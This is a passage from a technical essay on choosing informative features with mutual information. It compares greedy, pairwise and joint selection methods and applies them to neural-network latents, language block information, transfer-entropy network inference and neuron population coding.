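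On simulated linear problems with up to 50 variables, the procedure found about half of the relevant features with 1,000 samples and about nine in ten with 50,000. False positives stayed below 5% throughout. A short list from this method may therefore reflect too few samples rather than few relevant features.

### Cheaper scores

The conditional score becomes harder to estimate with each feature added. Sorting five features into ten bins each gives 100,000 possible combinations, most of which will not occur in a sample of a few thousand. Many published methods therefore replace the exact score with one that involves only two features at a time.

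Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, showed that many of these methods approximate the same quantity. By expanding the information that X carries about S and Y together in two different orders, one gets

I(X; Y | S) = I(X; Y) − I(X; S) + I(X; S | Y).

The first term on the right is the marginal score. The second, I(X; S), measures how strongly the candidate is associated with the chosen features overall, and the last measures the same association within each class. An association with S therefore lowers a candidate's score only to the extent that it is stronger overall than within classes.

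Brown and colleagues call the last two terms redundancy and conditional redundancy, but neither is redundancy in the sense of the partial information decomposition. Wollstadt and colleagues give the example of two independent fair coins and a target that is 1 only if both coins are 1. Although the coins are independent, they carry 0.311 bits of redundant information about the target by the measure Wollstadt and colleagues use.

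To avoid estimating anything about S as a whole, one can assume that the chosen features are independent of one another once X is known, both overall and within each class. The terms involving S then split into sums over the individual chosen features Xⱼ. Leaving out quantities that are the same for every candidate, the score becomes

I(X; Y) − Σ I(X; Xⱼ) + Σ I(X; Xⱼ | Y).

This step removes every interaction that involves the candidate and two or more chosen features at once. Three popular criteria then differ in what they do with the sums:

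- mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance) is I(X; Y) minus the average of I(X; Xⱼ). It drops the last sum, which amounts to assuming that any two features are independent within each class.
- JMI (joint mutual information) keeps both sums but averages them. It ranks candidates by the average of I(X; Y | Xⱼ), the information each adds to one chosen feature at a time.
- CMIM (conditional mutual information maximisation) takes the smallest I(X; Y | Xⱼ) instead of the average, so a candidate scores only as well as it does against the chosen feature that makes it most superfluous.

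Averaging also gives each pairwise association less weight as S grows, as if the analyst became more confident that the features were independent.

The next table compares these criteria with the exact score in four cases. The second and third cases start with nine neurons already chosen, each right 75% of the time, with independent errors. In the fourth, the target is 1 if an odd number of three fair coins are 1, and two of the coins are already in the set.

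| Candidate | Exact | mRMR | JMI | CMIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rare switch B, after A | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| A copy of one of the nine neurons | 0 | 0.037 | 0.127 | 0 |
| A tenth neuron with independent errors | 0.030 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| The third coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

mRMR can't tell the rare switch from an irrelevant feature, even with A already in the set. JMI finds the switch but gives the useless copy nearly as high a score as a genuinely new neuron, because eight of the nine comparisons don't reveal that it is a copy. CMIM handles both of these cases correctly. All three overstate what a tenth neuron adds by a factor of almost five, since they compare it with one chosen neuron at a time and never with the nine together. For the same reason, none of them finds the third coin.

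Brown and colleagues compared nine criteria on 15 standard datasets, using the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on the selected features. JMI had the best average rank for accuracy, 2.6, followed by mRMR at 3.6. Marginal ranking came sixth, at 5.4. The criteria that sum the penalties for association instead of averaging them generally did worse, because the total penalty grows as features are added and eventually outweighs the marginal score. Most of the differences were modest, and at the 99% confidence level JMI was distinguishable from only two of the other eight criteria.

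Two larger datasets from a feature-selection competition show the trade-off more clearly. In one, a handwriting task with 5,000 features and 6,000 training examples, the exact conditional score could pick only 13 features before all the rest looked equally irrelevant. Two of the ten that the researchers kept were decoys, and the error rate was 8.1%. With the approximations JMI, mRMR and CMIM, the error rate was between 2.9% and 3.5%. The exact score did worse because there was not enough data to estimate it.

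The other dataset, MADELON, is artificial, and its designers built it so that features have to be judged jointly. The error rate was 9.5% with JMI and 35.8% with mRMR, and 82% of the features mRMR selected were decoys. Marginal ranking, which ignores the features already chosen, had an error rate of 10.8%. On this dataset, ignoring them was much better than penalising a candidate's association with them without checking whether that association was useful.

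Brown and colleagues recommend JMI as the best compromise between accuracy and stability, where a stable selection is one that changes little when the data change slightly. For extremely small samples, they suggest starting with marginal ranking, which was the most stable. This seems reasonable as general advice, but their datasets were ordinary classification problems. In a network where many neurons are near-copies, JMI's weak penalty on copies may matter more, so CMIM is worth running alongside it.

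### A guarantee and its condition

Adding features has diminishing returns when a feature never adds more to a larger set than it would have added to a smaller set contained in it. Under this condition, greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best set of the same size, as Krause and Guestrin (2014) describe in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*.

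Suppose the best set has k features, and call the difference between its information and the current set's information the gap. Adding all k features to the current set would close the gap. Because returns diminish, their separate contributions add up to at least the gap, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it. Greedy selection picks a feature at least as good as that one, so each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the initial gap remains, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%. Greedy selection is therefore guaranteed to get at least 75% of the best set's information for k = 2, and 65% for k = 10.

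Mutual information has diminishing returns if the features are independent given the target. In that case

I(X; Y | S) = H(X | S) − H(X | Y).

The last term doesn't depend on S, and H(X | S) can't rise as S grows, so the gain from adding X can't rise either. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

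XOR is the most extreme violation of the condition. B adds 0 bits to an empty set and a full bit to a set that contains A, so its returns increase. In the first example, greedy selection gets 19% of the best pair's information, and it would get none if C were not a candidate.

The guarantee also depends on measuring information rather than accuracy. Krause and Guestrin prove that the value of observations for making decisions need not have diminishing returns, even when the observations are independent given the target. Repeated readings of F1 from the previous section illustrate this. The second reading leaves the error rate at 10%, but a third lowers it to 2.8%, because a majority vote now corrects any single mistake. Someone adding readings one by one and watching the error rate would stop after the first.

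The guarantee is hard to rely on for a trained network. Neurons in the same layer receive the same inputs, so they are rarely independent given a label. Even when they are, the guarantee ensures only that the greedy set is informative, and that set may share no features with the best one. This matters to anyone who wants to claim that these particular neurons carry the signal, though hardly to someone building a detector.

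### Searching for combinations

The obvious fix is to score small groups of features directly. In the first example, a search over all pairs finds A and B. Wollstadt and colleagues mention this option and that of starting the greedy search from random subsets, but note that both take too long to run unless there are few features.

An autoencoder with 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs and about 7 × 10¹¹ triples. At a million scores per second, the pairs would take a little over two minutes and the triples eight and a half days. With 262,144 latents, the pairs would take almost ten hours and the triples about 95 years. Searching pairs is often feasible, but it misses the three-coin example, and searching triples misses the addition of four numbers.

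Testing every combination also produces false positives. If no pair or triple carried any information and the analyst tested each at the 5% level, about 6.7 million pairs and 37 billion triples would pass by chance. A stricter threshold would solve this, but it would make weak interactions harder to detect. For on/off features, limiting the chance of any false positive among all the pairs to 5% means that a pair must score about six times as high as it would if it were the only one tested. Strong interactions such as XOR would still pass easily, but weak ones would need a larger sample.

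Sparse latents make the data problem much worse. Two independent latents that are each active on one token in a thousand are active together on one token in a million. A sample of ten million tokens would contain about ten tokens where both are active, and probably none where three such latents are. When a combination hardly ever occurs in the data, we can't learn what it does by choosing a different threshold.

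If the analyst ranks pairs by joint information, pairs containing one strong feature would fill the top of the list, because that feature belongs to 16,383 pairs and each carries at least as much information as the feature alone. Subtracting the two features' individual scores from their joint information avoids this, but the result is synergy minus redundancy, so it can hide synergy between features that also share information.

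A backward search instead starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the least useful one. In the first example, C adds nothing given A and B, while A and B each add 0.811 bits given the other two features, so the search removes C and keeps the right pair. However, its first step requires estimating the joint information of all the candidates together, which the forward search avoids.

*Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) introduces a method of this kind called PIDF. For each feature, PIDF looks for the group of other features with which that feature has the most synergy. It starts with all the others and removes those that mask the synergy, beginning with the ones most strongly associated with that feature. It then reports three numbers per feature: its marginal score, the largest amount of synergy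 found, and how much of the total is redundant with other features.

PIDF selected the correct features on all eight synthetic datasets, while the Wollstadt method did so on five. On the other three, which contained purely synergistic features, the Wollstadt method found none of the two or three correct features. This confirms the weakness of forward selection, but the datasets had only two to six features each, so an exhaustive search would also have been practical.

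PIDF assumes that features can't combine synergistically to duplicate the information in another feature. The first example breaks this assumption, since A and B together provide information about C although neither does alone. With exact values, PIDF's rules would select A and B but also keep C, because the check for duplicates compares features only in pairs. Keeping an unnecessary feature is a much smaller error than missing the two that matter. The larger obstacle is the amount of computation, which grows with the square of the number of features. For 16,384 latents, PIDF would need about 268 million comparisons and would have to train neural networks to estimate the information in each.

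*MINERVA* (Muvunza, Kraev and colleagues, 2025) avoids a step-by-step search. It trains a neural network to estimate the information that all the features jointly carry about the target. It then gives each feature a weight and continues training with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, so only features that contribute to the estimate keep non-zero weights. The method can therefore keep a feature that is useless alone but informative in combination with others.

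One test used 30 random whole-number features and a target that was 1 if two particular features were equal. No single feature carries any information about the target. Given 50,000 samples, MINERVA and FOCI selected exactly those two features, while five other methods kept all 30. A harder test had 40 features, and the target followed one formula if two features were equal and a different formula otherwise. MINERVA found all ten relevant features. The other methods, which also had to choose ten, found between three and eight of the relevant ones, and none found both features that determined the formula. A prediction model trained on MINERVA's ten features explained 85% of the variance in new data, compared with 80% for a model trained on all 40.

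The advantage disappeared on real data. Muvunza and colleagues used three million card transactions, 0.1% of them fraudulent, with 214 features. On a combined measure of precision and recall, a model with all the features scored 0.750. With the 160 features that MINERVA selected under a mild penalty, it scored 0.746, and with the 90 selected under a stronger one, 0.736. Dropping more than half the features with so small a drop in score is useful, but there is no sign that MINERVA found interactions that the simpler methods had missed. The fraud data may contain few pure interactions, or the network may not have learned them. If the network fails to learn an interaction in the first stage, nothing prevents the penalty from removing the features involved.

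These tests involve at most a few hundred features, and those with known answers involve at most 40. They show that the newer methods can find combinations that greedy selection misses, but not that the methods would do so among 16,384 latents. At that scale, it is more realistic to reduce the list of candidates first. Marginal scores would eliminate A and B, but an analyst could instead keep only the units that feed into a particular attention head, for example. With 200 candidates, there are 19,900 pairs and 1.3 million triples, few enough to search them all and then check the best ones on fresh data.

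## Choosing how much of a sequence to score together

Suppose a sequence consists of ten random bits followed by an eleventh token that gives their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the ten are 1 and 0 otherwise. No single bit carries any information about the eleventh token, and neither does any set of nine, because the missing bit is equally likely to make the parity 0 or 1. All ten together determine the token and so carry 1 bit of information about it. An analyst who scores the earlier tokens one at a time, or the nine preceding tokens as a block, would find no sign that the eleventh token depends on its past.

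This is the three-coin example with more coins. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten tokens from the previous thousand, which is far too many to search. But a sequence has an order, so the analyst can treat a stretch of neighbouring tokens as a single variable without searching through subsets. The hard part is then deciding how long the stretch should be.

### Pairs of tokens and pairs of blocks

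Researchers usually measure dependence over distance with two-point mutual information, the information between two tokens that are d positions apart. If W(t) is the token at position t, this is

I(W(t); W(t + d)).

The analyst collects all such pairs in a body of text, counts how often each combination occurs, and repeats the calculation for other distances. In a recording over time, d is a time lag.

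Bipartite mutual information, or block information, instead compares two whole blocks. Cut a stretch of L tokens into a first block X and a second block Y. Then

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where each block counts as one variable whose value is the entire string of tokens in it.

In the parity example, the two-point information is 0 at every distance, while the block information is 1 bit at every cut of the eleven tokens. A reader at the cut also has to remember one bit to predict the rest as well as possible, namely whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

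The two-point measure is still common. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) compares synthetic sequences with natural languages and treats long-range two-point information as the statistic that best distinguishes them. In natural language, two-point information falls from about 2 bits at distance 1 to between 0.1 and 0.5 bits at distance 512. *Do Quantum Models Scale Like LLMs?* (2026) uses a pairwise score to compare text with measurements on arrays of atoms. Such scores describe pairs correctly, but they are a poor guide to how much long-range structure a sequence has.

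### Strong pairs with little structure

Chen, Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, give a simple example of this: a string that repeats a single token, chosen with equal probability from M options. The two-point information is log₂ M at every distance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 15.6 bits whether two tokens are adjacent or a million positions apart. By this measure the string has far stronger long-range dependence than any natural language, yet the previous token alone is enough to predict the next. The block information is also 15.6 bits, but it does not grow with block length, because the blocks share only the identity of the repeated token.

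Chen and colleagues also constructed two families of sequences of normally distributed variables, up to 65,536 variables long. In both families, the two-point information between the variables furthest apart falls as the same power of the sequence length. But the block information grows as a power of the length in one family and only logarithmically in the other.

The difference comes from how the sequences are built. Each sequence is four times as long as the one before it. In the first family, each new sequence combines three independent copies of the previous one with an equally long run of random noise, mixing corresponding entries so that every group of four neighbours blends one entry from each. Cutting the new sequence in half cuts all three copies in half, and mixing within groups on either side of the cut doesn't change the information shared between the two halves. Each sequence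 therefore has roughly three times the block information of the one before it, which gives an exponent of log 3 / log 4, or about 0.79.

The second family uses one copy and three runs of noise. Making the sequence four times longer in this family adds only a roughly constant amount of block information, which comes from a further step that correlates neighbouring groups. An analyst with only the two-point scores at maximum distance couldn't tell the families apart.

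### Measuring block information in real text

Probabilities can be estimated by counting for pairs of tokens but not for blocks, since almost every string of 500 tokens occurs only once in any collection. Chen and colleagues therefore used probabilities from a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in place of the true ones. They applied the model to PG19, a collection of books published before 1919, and to Wikipedia.

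Their direct estimator uses the probability q that the model assigns to the second block, once with the first block as context and once without it. The estimate is the average of

log q(Y | X) − log q(Y).

The other estimator, vCLUB, compares the probability of the true second block with the probabilities of second blocks taken from other texts.

In both collections, block information grew approximately as a power of the length, L^β. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, report that Chen and colleagues found exponents of about 0.57 to 0.76, depending on the model, corpus and estimator. When Chen and colleagues cut the text into unequal blocks, the exponents ranged from about 0.6 to 0.83. With an exponent of 0.7, a text ten times as long has about five times the block information. The fits for unequal blocks imply roughly 2,000 bits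 for a text of 4,096 tokens.

Chen and colleagues argue that the true exponent is probably higher. A language model assigns probabilities as if a text starts at its beginning, so it gives too little probability to a block that starts mid-sentence with no context. This inflates the estimate, mainly for short blocks. Chen and colleagues reduced this effect by using word counts to help estimate the first two tokens. For long blocks, the main error is in the other term, because a model can't make full use of a long first block. The second block then appears less predictable than it is, and the estimate comes out too low. If the estimates are too high for short blocks and too low for long ones, the fitted curve is too flat.

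They expect vCLUB to have a similar but larger bias because it gave smaller exponents. This argument concerns the likely direction of the errors, not their size, but results from other models support it. Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller model that probably approximates language less well, gave lower block information for long texts.

Estimates based on file compression err in the other direction. They replace entropy with the size of the compressed text, and imperfect compression can make the exponent too high. Lufkin and colleagues report exponents of 0.94 to 0.95 from an earlier study of this kind.

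The power law itself is an old idea. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg reanalysed Claude Shannon's experiments, in which people guessed the next letter of a text, and proposed that the total entropy of a text grows as the square root of its length. A weaker version allows each token to add a fixed amount of new information as well:

H(L) = hL + AL^β.

For two equal halves, the block information is 2H(L/2) − H(L). The terms with h, the rate at which unpredictable new material arrives, cancel and leave A(2^(1−β) − 1)L^β. Block information therefore shows the power law even when h is unknown. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) describes Hilberg's law as a plausible universal of language.

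Lufkin and colleagues have since repeated the measurement with Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 models on long documents and found power-law growth over many orders of magnitude in length. They caution that the difference between two model scores need not equal the true mutual information, or even bound it.

*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) finds that certain other entropies of text fit a power of the logarithm of length, at the lengths researchers can study. Those entropies give more weight to frequent strings, so this finding doesn't directly contradict power-law growth of block information. The distinction matters for theory because power-law growth rules out a description of the source with finitely many parameters, while a source with logarithmic growth may have one. In either case, an analyst choosing a window can expect block information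 to keep rising with length.

### Bias at long distances

Two-point scores are easier to estimate, but they are least reliable at long distances. Entropy estimated from counts tends to be too low, and the error is worse for pairs of tokens because a vocabulary of M tokens has M² possible pairs. Mutual information is the sum of the two single-token entropies minus the pair's entropy, so the estimate comes out too high. This bias hardly matters at short distances, but it stays about the same at long distances while the true score approaches zero. The curve therefore levels off above zero, which is easy to mistake for long-range dependence.

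Chen and colleagues handled this by fitting Ad^(−α) + C to the scores and subtracting the constant C as bias. The corrected scores then followed a power law in both collections, although Wikipedia had enough long articles only for distances up to 256. They note that C was at most a hundredth of the smallest two-token entropy they measured, 12.5 nats (18 bits), but that still allows a bias of up to 0.18 bits, which would be larger than a score of 0.1 bits.

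The correction also assumes the power law it is supposed to reveal. If the true scores leveled off, the fit would remove the plateau as if it were bias. A more independent check is to score pairs of tokens from different documents, which should share almost no information, and subtract that baseline. *Do Quantum Models Scale Like LLMs?* also corrects its pairwise scores against a null baseline.

### What a model has to remember

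Block information sets a requirement on a model's memory. Anything in the first block that helps to predict the second has to pass through whatever the model has stored at the cut. Chen and colleagues call this the history state, and they prove that the block information a model can capture is at most

C · dim(z) + log M,

where dim(z) is the number of values in the history state, M is the size of the vocabulary, and C here is a constant that depends on how much each value can hold.

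The model's predictions for the second block depend on the first block only through the history state and the latest token. Processing can't create information about the original text, so the predictions can't reflect more information than the state and token contain. A history state of a thousand 16-bit numbers holds at most 16,000 bits, and the latest token holds at most log₂ M bits.

A transformer stores vectors called keys and values for every past token, so its history state grows in proportion to the text. Recurrent networks and state-space models instead update a fixed-size state at every token, and that state will eventually be too small if block information keeps growing as a power of the length.

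To test this, Chen and colleagues trained models on 4,096-token sequences from PG19. A 125-million-parameter GPT-2 transformer and a 130-million-parameter Mamba state-space model did about equally well early in the sequence, but the transformer did better later. A 355-million-parameter GPT-2 did worse than a 790-million-parameter Mamba at the start but matched it by the end.

The theorem would lead us to expect this pattern, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. The fits above imply that a text of this length has about 2,000 bits of block information, and even a state of a thousand 16-bit numbers can hold eight times as much. A more likely explanation is that small Mamba models use their memory inefficiently and are still far from the theoretical limit. Chen and colleagues describe the condition as necessary but not sufficient for modelling long texts.

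### Choosing a context window

Analysts often choose a context window by plotting two-point scores and cutting the text where the curve gets close to zero. The parity example shows that this can discard everything relevant. For the string of identical tokens, the same method would keep the entire history even though one token is enough.

A better approach is to measure how much a longer window improves the prediction. Let h(C) now be the uncertainty that remains about the next token when the model has the previous C tokens. Lufkin and colleagues show that if a text has similar structure at all scales, the gain from doubling the window, h(C) − h(2C), shrinks as C^(−η), where η = 1 − β and β is the exponent of the block information.

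With β = 0.7, each doubling brings 81% of the gain from the one before. If this pattern continued indefinitely, all further doublings together would bring more than four times the gain from the latest one. A small gain from one doubling is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the text doesn't matter.

Lengthening the window can yield no gain even when a still longer window would help. In the parity example, windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens provide no information, but a window of 16 includes all ten bits and provides the full bit of information. It is therefore safer to start with the longest window that compute allows, then look for a shorter one that does as well. The scoring model must also be able to use the dependence, since a language model that can't compute parity would show no gain even with the 16-token window.

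A block score doesn't show which tokens in the block matter. The analyst can find them by removing tokens from the full window one at a time, as in the backward search in the previous section. In the parity example, removing any of the ten bits loses the whole bit of information. In the string of identical tokens, removing any single token loses no information, so the analyst has to keep removing them until only one is left.

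### Choosing lags in neural recordings

Neuroscientists face a similar choice when they infer from recordings which neurons or brain regions influence one another. The candidates are the past values of every region at several time lags, and selecting them by pairwise scores tends to keep too many.

Suppose region A produces a new coin toss at each time step. Region B copies A's previous value correctly 90% of the time, and region C copies B's previous value with the same accuracy. A's value two steps back then matches C's present value 82% of the time, so it carries 0.320 bits about C even though A has no direct connection to C. B's value one step back carries 0.531 bits, and once it is known, A's earlier value adds no further information. A pairwise method selects both, while a method that conditions on the features already chosen selects only B.

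The usual score for this task is transfer entropy, the information that a source's past carries about a target's present once the target's own past is known. Pairwise transfer entropy is computed for each source separately. *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* (Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues, 2019) develops a multivariate version that chooses sources and lags together. The method first selects the past values of the target that help to predict its present. It then adds past values of other regions by greedy selection with pruning, as in the previous section, and finally tests whether the remaining source values are informative as a group.

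With 100 regions and five lags, the greedy search starts with 495 candidates, one for each lag of each of the other 99 regions. In simulated networks of up to 100 nodes, with 10,000 time samples, precision (the share of reported connections that are real) and recall (the share of real connections that the method finds) both averaged more than 98%. Like other greedy methods, though, the search would find none of the ten bits in the parity example.

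*Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information* (Novelli and Lizier, 2021) compared this multivariate method with pairwise ones. They simulated activity on networks with known connections so they could count the mistakes. In one test, the networks had 200 nodes, most with few connections and a few hubs with up to about 50. With 10,000 samples, the multivariate method recovered the connections almost perfectly. Pairwise mutual information had average precision and recall below 40%. Pairwise transfer entropy found nearly all the real connections but added many false ones. Pairwise methods could inflate the number of incoming connections to an ordinary node more than tenfold, making hubs hard to identify.

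Collecting more data lowered the precision of pairwise transfer entropy. An indirect connection like the one from A to C carries real information, so even a very weak one passes a significance test given enough samples. For a network of 200 nodes, Novelli and Lizier set a strict threshold of 0.01/200 for each possible connection. By a standard approximation, an indirect connection carrying 0.002 bits would pass less than 1% of the time with 1,000 samples and almost 90% of the time with 10,000. A stricter threshold isn't a good remedy because it also removes weak direct connections. Similarly, in a billion tokens of text, almost every distance will have a significant two-point score.

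Pairwise methods can still be the better choice for short recordings. With 1,000 samples, pairwise transfer entropy found more of the real connections than the multivariate method in networks where most connections were between neighbours. Nearby sources share much of the same information, which raises their separate scores, but once the multivariate method conditions on one source, the next adds little. The multivariate method found more of the real connections in more randomly connected networks of the same size.

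Most of these simulations used linear dynamics and a single known lag of one time step. A more realistic test simulated 76 regions of a macaque brain with nonlinear activity and varying delays, and allowed lags of up to four steps, or 60 milliseconds. The multivariate method again reported fewer false connections than the pairwise methods, but it missed more real ones, and its precision was clearly lower than in the linear tests. Novelli and Lizier think one likely reason is that they kept only every thirtieth time point, which hides the steps by which one region affects another.

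Much of the existing literature relies on pairwise scores. *Inferring effective networks of spiking neurons*, which applies the multivariate method to the firing times of individual neurons, notes that the earlier transfer-entropy studies it lists were all pairwise. Some of them reported densely interconnected groups of hubs. Novelli and Lizier found that pairwise methods exaggerate this interconnection, so those reports are worth reanalyzing where the recordings are long enough. The multivariate method multiplies the running time by roughly the number of sources per target. With a fast linear estimator, it took less than two hours per target on one processor core for networks of up to 200 nodes.

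## Choosing how many units to score together

A layer of a network raises the same problem as a stretch of text. Scoring its neurons one at a time can miss information that appears only when many are combined, and a layer has no natural order to suggest which ones to group. Single scores failed in the XOR examples because the features interacted, but they can also fail without interaction when each of many units carries very little information.

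### Many weak units

Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and half of all texts are in French. One neuron is right 70% of the time about whether a text is French, so it scores 0.119 bits. Another 401 neurons are each right 55% of the time, with independent errors, and score 0.007 bits. The remaining 9,598 are useless.

The strong neuron ranks first, with about sixteen times the score of any other. Yet a majority vote of the 401 weak neurons is correct about 98% of the time. On average, about 221 of them vote correctly, and this number typically varies by about 10 from text to text, so it rarely drops below the 201 needed for a majority. A majority vote of 29 weak neurons is enough to match the strong neuron's accuracy.

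The weak neurons' scores add up to 2.9 bits, but together they carry only about 0.9 bits, so the group's usefulness doesn't come from synergy. Searching through pairs wouldn't find the group either, because the best pair is the strong neuron plus any weak one, with 0.125 bits.

The weak neurons would at least rank above the useless ones if the probabilities were known exactly, but many don't when the probabilities are estimated from 1,000 texts. The highest-scoring useless neuron will typically appear about 56% accurate, which is better than the average weak neuron. To keep the chance of any false positive among 10,000 tests below 5%, the analyst has to require a sample accuracy of about 57.2%. This threshold corresponds to 0.015 bits, twice the information a weak neuron actually provides. Only about 8% of the weak neurons, or 32 of the 401, meet it. The analyst would need about 2,900 texts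 to detect 80% of them.

The next table shows how well different selections from this sample would predict the language of new texts. In the second and fourth rows, each neuron's vote is weighted according to how accurate the neuron looked in the sample.

| Neurons kept | Number | Accuracy on new texts |
|---|---|---|
| The strong neuron | 1 | 70% |
| All that pass the corrected test | about 33 | 76% |
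| All that pass an uncorrected 5% test | about 836 | 89% |
| Every neuron in the layer | 10,000 | 87% |
| The weak neurons, if the analyst knew which they were | 401 | 98% |

More than half of the neurons that pass the uncorrected test are useless, but as a set they predict far better than the neurons that pass the corrected test. An analyst needs the corrected test to claim that a particular neuron is informative, but should not use it to filter neurons when measuring how much information the layer carries, because it discards most of that information.

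The 98% also depends on the neurons making their errors independently. Suppose the weak neurons all respond to one hidden signal that is right about the language 80% of the time, and each neuron agrees with that signal a little over 58% of the time. Each neuron is still right 55% of the time and still scores 0.007 bits, so the ranking doesn't change. But a vote of all 401 reproduces the hidden signal, including its errors, so the vote is right 80% of the time and adding more neurons of the same kind would not help.

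*How to read neuron-dropping curves?* (Lebedev, 2014) makes the same distinction for brain recordings. Noise private to each cell averages out as cells are added, while noise common to all of them does not. It adds that a decoder can sometimes subtract the common noise by using cells that carry the noise but little of the signal. These cells serve the same function as the disturbance neuron in the French example.

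### Cells that fail the test

Neuroscientists have debated for decades whether the brain represents things with a few specialised cells or with large populations. Researchers can now record thousands of cells at once, so they can compare the cells that pass a test individually with those that don't.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, analysed 8,991 cells in the visual cortex of a mouse that was looking at striped patterns in 32 orientations. Identifying the orientation takes 5 bits. They measured how often each cell was active for each pattern, assumed that the cells were independent given the pattern, and used this model to estimate the information in groups of different sizes. The remaining uncertainty shrank roughly as

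H(pattern | N cells) ∝ e^(−λN),

so each additional cell removed about the same fraction of what was left. Sixty-three cells chosen at random were enough to halve the uncertainty, and 613 brought the information to within 1% of the maximum.

Li and colleagues then separated the 2,651 cells that responded significantly to at least seven of the patterns from the other 6,340. The rate λ was 0.016 for the significant cells and 0.007 for the rest, so two or three "non-significant" cells were about as useful as one significant cell. According to the model, fewer than a thousand non-significant cells would identify the orientation almost perfectly. The label is loose, though, because these cells may respond significantly to as many as six patterns.

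Under the independence assumption, the model predicted the correlations between cells quite accurately for the striped patterns. It was less accurate for natural images and for cells in the hippocampus that track a mouse's location, and it missed strong correlations among 53 cells in a salamander's retina. As the hidden-signal example shows, a model that ignores shared errors can greatly overstate how much information a large group carries.

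Panniello, Gillon and colleagues (2024), in *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex*, used a decoder instead, which can take shared noise into account. Eight mice learned to lick or not lick depending on where a pole touched their whiskers, while the researchers imaged cells in the part of the cortex that processes touch. They called a cell discriminative if a decoder using only that cell beat 95% of the results from shuffled data. By the last stage of learning, about 20% of cells were discriminative for the animal's choice.

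The cells that failed were still useful, since a decoder that used only non-discriminative cells extracted more information about the choice late in training than at the start. Adding them to a discriminative cell helped much less. Late in training, the median gain was 0.02 bits, although the top 5% of cells gained more than 0.27 bits. At the start of training, the median change was −0.16 bits, because a decoder with a limited number of trials does worse when it has many uninformative inputs.

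The share of cells that count as informative also depends heavily on the test. When Panniello and colleagues calculated mutual information directly from each cell's activity, more than half the cells had significant information about the choice late in training, compared with the 20% that passed the decoder test. A result like "only a fifth of cells encode the choice" therefore partly reflects the test and the number of trials.

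### Failing for other reasons

A cell can also fail because the analyst measures the wrong aspect of its activity. *Spike-timing-dependent ensemble encoding by non-classically responsive cortical neurons* (Insanally, Carcea and colleagues, 2019) describes recordings from 177 cells in the auditory and frontal cortex of 15 rats that had learned to respond to one tone and ignore others. By the usual criteria, 107 of these cells did not respond to the task, because their average firing rate neither changed after a tone nor built up before the rat's action.

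Insanally and colleagues then decoded the tone from the intervals between a cell's successive spikes. Of the 107 apparently unresponsive cells, 28 carried significant information about whether the tone was the target. Combining two to eight cells improved decoding of the tone in both areas, and of the rat's choice in frontal cortex. Some apparently unresponsive cells were as informative as cells with classical responses. Adding more cells to an analysis of average firing rates might never have revealed this information, so it makes sense to try another measure of activity before concluding that a code is distributed.

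Information may also lie in the coordination between cells. Londei, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2025), in *Out of the single‐neuron straitjacket*, found that some cells in the frontal cortex of two macaques distinguished between the animals' options only in the spikes they fired in coordination with particular other cells. The researchers had recorded only three or four cells at a time on average, so this effect doesn't depend on large numbers of cells, and an analyst would look for it by scoring small groups jointly.

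### Ensembles in prefrontal cortex

The evidence that a population can be informative when hardly any of its cells are selective is sometimes weaker than it seems. In *Encoding of Spatial Attention by Primate Prefrontal Cortex Neuronal Ensembles* (Backen, Treue and Martinez-Trujillo, 2018), two macaques attended to one of two moving dot patterns while electrodes recorded from their prefrontal cortex. The researchers tried to decode which location the animal was attending to and which way the dots were moving, with a chance accuracy of 50% for both.

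| Monkey and variable | Selective units | Median accuracy of the best ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| S, attended location | 11% | 61% |
| R, direction of motion | 25% | 73% |
| S, direction of motion | 41% | 89% |
| R, attended location | 44% | 89% |

Decoding worked well where many single units were selective and poorly where few were. The attended location in monkey S is the case that could show that units scored together carry information that single units miss, because about as many units seemed selective for it as in shuffled data. Backen and colleagues describe a consistent trend towards decoding above chance there, but it wasn't statistically significant. A later test on correct trials gave a significant accuracy of 56%, but they had chosen the ensemble for its accuracy on largely the same trials.

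The study also compared marginal ranking with greedy selection, using decoding accuracy as the score. Greedy selection reached a higher maximum accuracy in all nine recording sessions, for both variables, though usually by only a few percentage points. Part of this advantage is probably an artefact, because the study reports the same cross-validated accuracy that the greedy method used to choose each unit, so lucky estimates inflate the result. Measuring the real advantage would have required scoring the finished ensembles on trials not used for selection.

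When Backen and colleagues shuffled the trials to remove correlated noise between units, most of the greedy ensembles for motion direction became less accurate, while the ranked ones hardly changed. The greedy method seems to have picked units whose shared noise a decoder could cancel out, though some of that cancellation may have been luck.

### When a few cells are enough

Ranking single cells works very well in the rat barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. In *High Stimulus-Related Information in Barrel Cortex Inhibitory Interneurons*, Reyes-Puerta, Kim and colleagues (2015) moved one whisker at a time in anaesthetised rats and decoded which whisker it was. In a representative experiment with two whiskers and 74 cells, decoding was 93% accurate with the nine most informative cells and 93.5% accurate with the whole population.

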